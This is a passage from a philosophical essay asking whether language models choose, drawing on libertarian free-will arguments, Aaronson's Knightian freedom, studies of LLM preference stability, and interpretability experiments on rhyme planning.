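Libertarians have several replies. In Robert Kane's example, a businesswoman named Anne is hurrying to an important meeting when she sees an assault. She has reasons to stop and reasons to go on. Kane holds that either choice would be hers, because she would make it voluntarily and for her own reasons. Christopher Franklin adds that the replays only illustrate what it means for a choice to be undetermined, which libertarians accepted from the start. Cogley (2015), in *Rolling Back the Luck Problem for Libertarianism*, finds this incomplete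 and cites Markus Schlosser's objection that even if Anne is able to stop and able to go on, she also needs the power to select one of them.

Shabo makes the same point with a thought experiment in which scientists have hidden a device in a woman's head. Just before she decides whether to accept a bet, the device scrambles the signals in her brain and makes accepting and refusing equally likely. Nobody would say that the result is up to her. Now suppose that the device fails to switch on, and her own undetermined deliberation happens to give the same even odds. If the decision were replayed many times, she would accept in some replays and refuse in others, even though everything before the decision was the same. Shabo asks what makes this decision more her own than the scrambled one. A sampling program interferes less than the device, because it keeps the odds that the network has computed,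 but it is just as plainly a randomizer.

Some libertarians say that the agent herself, and not just events inside her, causes a free action. According to Speaks (2009), in *van Inwagen's criticism of agent-causal theories*, van Inwagen applies the replay argument to this view too. If Alice causes the brain event that leads to lying in some replays and the one that leads to honesty in others, which one she causes still seems random.

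Buchak disputes van Inwagen's first step, that the share of lies would settle. That step relies on the law of large numbers, which applies only to events that already have a fixed probability. Without one, Alice might lie once, tell the truth 9 times, lie 90 times, tell the truth 900 times, and so on, so that the share of lies keeps swinging between about 1/11 and 10/11. Buchak suggests that free acts may have no definite probability before the agent acts, and argues that physics doesn't clearly rule this out. Pruss (2022) separately objects that a settled share can't be evidence against an agent's control, because no other pattern in the replays would be evidence for it.

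Buchak points out a real gap in the argument, though she admits that nobody could test the first step even in principle. Her reply also separates people from models more sharply than Kane's does, because a sampled "no" had a definite probability and Alice's lie may not have had one. Kane's reply would help a model if the network contained something like reasons for "yes" and reasons for "no", because either answer would then express some of them. Finding out whether it does requires examining the network, since replaying the draw can't show what reasons it contains.

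### Unpredictability that no copy could remove

Buchak's suggestion resembles a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) leaves most of the subject of free will to philosophers and concentrates on what he calls Knightian freedom. A system has Knightian freedom only if outsiders can't work out even the odds of what it will do. The term comes from economics, where uncertainty is called Knightian if nobody can reliably express it in probabilities. No one can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but physics gives exact odds, so Aaronson counts the atom as mechanistic. He regards Knightian freedom as necessary for free will but doesn't claim that it is enough.

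Aaronson replaces a philosophical question with a physical one, as Turing did when he replaced "Can machines think?" with a game. He asks whether a machine that obeys the laws of physics could scan a living person's brain without destroying it and then give correct odds for everything she will do. This might be impossible. Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. If brains amplify such tiny, uncopyable details until they affect decisions, every copy of a person would lack details that affect her decisions. Aaronson says that nobody knows whether brains work this way, and he is sceptical that they do. He also doesn't think that the brain is a quantum computer. If brains turned out to be as predictable as a computer with a random-number generator, he would consider the proposal refuted.

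A language model is a computer with a random-number generator. Anyone with a copy of its parameters can calculate the 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the high street, and anyone who also copies the state of an ordinary generator can list the answers in advance. By Aaronson's standard the model has no freedom, and a higher temperature wouldn't give it any. Random numbers from a radioactive source wouldn't either, because the odds would still be known.

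Aaronson accepts that a person can be free in a universe that runs on impersonal laws, but not if someone actually builds a machine that gives correct odds for all her choices and lets her check them afterwards. By that standard, if the company that sells copies of the dead could have made a perfect facsimile of Otto while he was alive, the facsimile would have shown that he wasn't free.

Many people find that implausible because they think that we are predictable when we act for reasons. List makes this point with his own choice of drinks. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI safety, made it to Aaronson in a comment on his blog post *My podcast with Dan Faggella*. She wrote that she computes her decisions from what she remembers and wants, and that she is largely predictable because she has reasons for what she does.

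Both sides can agree that Keller's friends know how she will vote. They disagree about whatever a perfect predictor might still miss. Aaronson thinks that if a machine could predict everything a person does, we would fully understand that person and no longer need the word "free". But if what the predictor misses has nothing to do with Keller's deliveries or her other reasons, it is hard to see how it makes her vote more her own. A good predictor would have to take her reasons into account, so its success wouldn't show that she had none. Unpredictability seems a better test of whether someone can copy a person than of whether that person chooses.

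### Preferences that hold, and some that don't

If choosing means acting on reasons, the answers of a model that chooses should change when something relevant changes and otherwise stay the same. Researchers have tested both predictions, with mixed results.

Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, had nine open-weight models express preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most likely outcomes settled after a few repetitions of the question, and stayed stable when the researchers changed the temperature, always took the most likely token, reworded the prompt or reordered the options. The models disagreed widely with each other, however, and the answers depended more on the model than on the phrasing. This shows that the preferences come from the particular network and not from the random number used to draw each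 answer, but it doesn't show that the network has reasons for them, since a model that answers "oak" whenever anyone asks for a tree is equally stable.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports the opposite for questions about values. The models' survey answers shifted a great deal when the study switched the options between ascending and descending order or varied the form of the reply, though neither changes what the question means. Their preferences between versions of a cover letter were also unstable. In these cases the layout partly determined the answer, which makes it harder to attribute the answer to the model's values.

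The two results may be compatible. A small disturbance can't easily reverse the order of two answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, but it can if the probabilities are 0.36 and 0.34. Models may have clear favourites among airlines and restaurants but be closer to a tie on contested values. If so, layout has the largest effect on the answers pollsters care about most.

A model's answers can also be too stable. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared how people and models rated scenarios before and after wording changes that altered the scenarios' meaning. People's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points, while the averages for four models ranged from 0.42 to 1.25. The highest was for Centaur, which Binz and colleagues had trained on human choices. The models gave too much weight to what the two versions had in common. If someone gave a model Keller's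 reasons and then changed one of them by altering a few words, the model might still give the same answer.

In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), eight models chose between a research direction that a paper's authors had recommended and an alternative. In 169 recorded cases, a model stably preferred the alternative. The recommended direction was more similar to the rest of the text in 76.9 per cent of these cases, so the models were not simply picking the more similar option, and their choices may depend on content. However, their behaviour varied substantially across four versions of the prompt.

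Longer answers can also change the result. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values models favoured in short answers to everyday dilemmas with those they favoured when they had to give five or ten arguments. How well the two matched depended on the number of arguments. A person who changes her mind after thinking of more arguments is responding to reasons. If a model's verdict depends on how many arguments the researcher asks for, the researcher's instruction also partly controls it.

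Some models even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that one model can contain several rankings, each of which may be consistent. Suppose a model ranks three plans for the high street in one of these ways, each a third of the time:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking 1 | Ban cars | One-way traffic | No change |
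| Ranking 2 | One-way traffic | No change | Ban cars |
| Ranking 3 | No change | Ban cars | One-way traffic |

When asked to compare two plans at a time, the model will prefer the ban to one-way traffic, one-way traffic to no change, and no change to the ban, each in two runs out of three. Three residents who each held one of these rankings would produce the same cycle if they voted. On this account, something in the model could still have stable preferences despite the inconsistent answers, but the model as a whole has no single preference that controls them. If chance or wording determines which ranking applies, the ranking only partly explains the answer.

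### A rhyme settled in advance

All these studies compare prompts with answers. Other researchers test control more directly by changing something inside the network and seeing whether the answer changes. They have studied rhyme most closely. Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "bread". A model could write most of the second line and select a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could have "instead" ready before the line begins and write towards it.

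Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), they suppressed the features for the planned word and activated those for a different one. The ending changed only when they did this at the line break before the second line, several tokens before the rhyme. Something inside the network therefore helped determine a word before the program printed it. In the game where a model claims to have had 7 in mind, nothing shows that there was a 7 before the question came.

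In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3, a family of open models. They altered the features for the rhyme and measured how soon the new second line departed from the original, then compared this with how soon lines diverged through random sampling alone at temperature 1. Altering the rhyme had no more effect than sampling in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but it had more in models with 8 and 14 billion, even when the program always took the most likely token. So in the larger models, an internal state that represents how the line should end also influences the words before the ending. The measure records only where two lines first differ, so it can't show how well the new words suit the new ending.

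Results from other models are less clear. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) replaced part of a network's internal activity with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the replacement took effect at the line break from about the thirtieth layer on. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it worked only at the last word of the first line. This is weaker evidence of a plan, because replacing the activity there may only change the sound that the next line has to match.

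*What's the plan?* (2026) found that some models respond at the line break, though somewhat less than at the last word. *Planning or Improvisation?*, which tested open models on a single consumer graphics card, found no effect there. Its method starts from features that write the rhyming word, so it could miss a plan that takes another form. The disagreement is about where a plan is and which models have one, and it is too early to say that all large models plan their rhymes.

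*What's the plan?* also extends the method to answering questions. A model that is going to say "an eye" has to produce "an" first, so a plan for the noun could affect the article. When the researchers pushed the network towards one noun or another, the frequency of each answer changed. In the rhyming experiments, most of the internal state's effect on the rhyme passed through two attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another.

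Keshet could accept all these results, because a network can plan a rhyme without making a promise or regarding the plan as its own. But the experiments make it harder to describe generation as only statistical selection, because the probabilities at each step depend on states that represent something later in the text, and changing those states changes the text in a predictable direction.

None of the rhyme experiments concerns an opinion. A comparable test of the high street question would start with a model that has read about Keller and gives "no" a probability of 0.9. Researchers would suppress whatever represents her early deliveries and, separately, whatever represents the colour of her shop front. If the probability fell to 0.4 in the first case and stayed at 0.9 in the second, the model's answer would depend partly on the deliveries, as Keller's own decision does. They would have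 to compare probabilities rather than single answers, because the same random number could produce "no" at both probabilities and hide the change.
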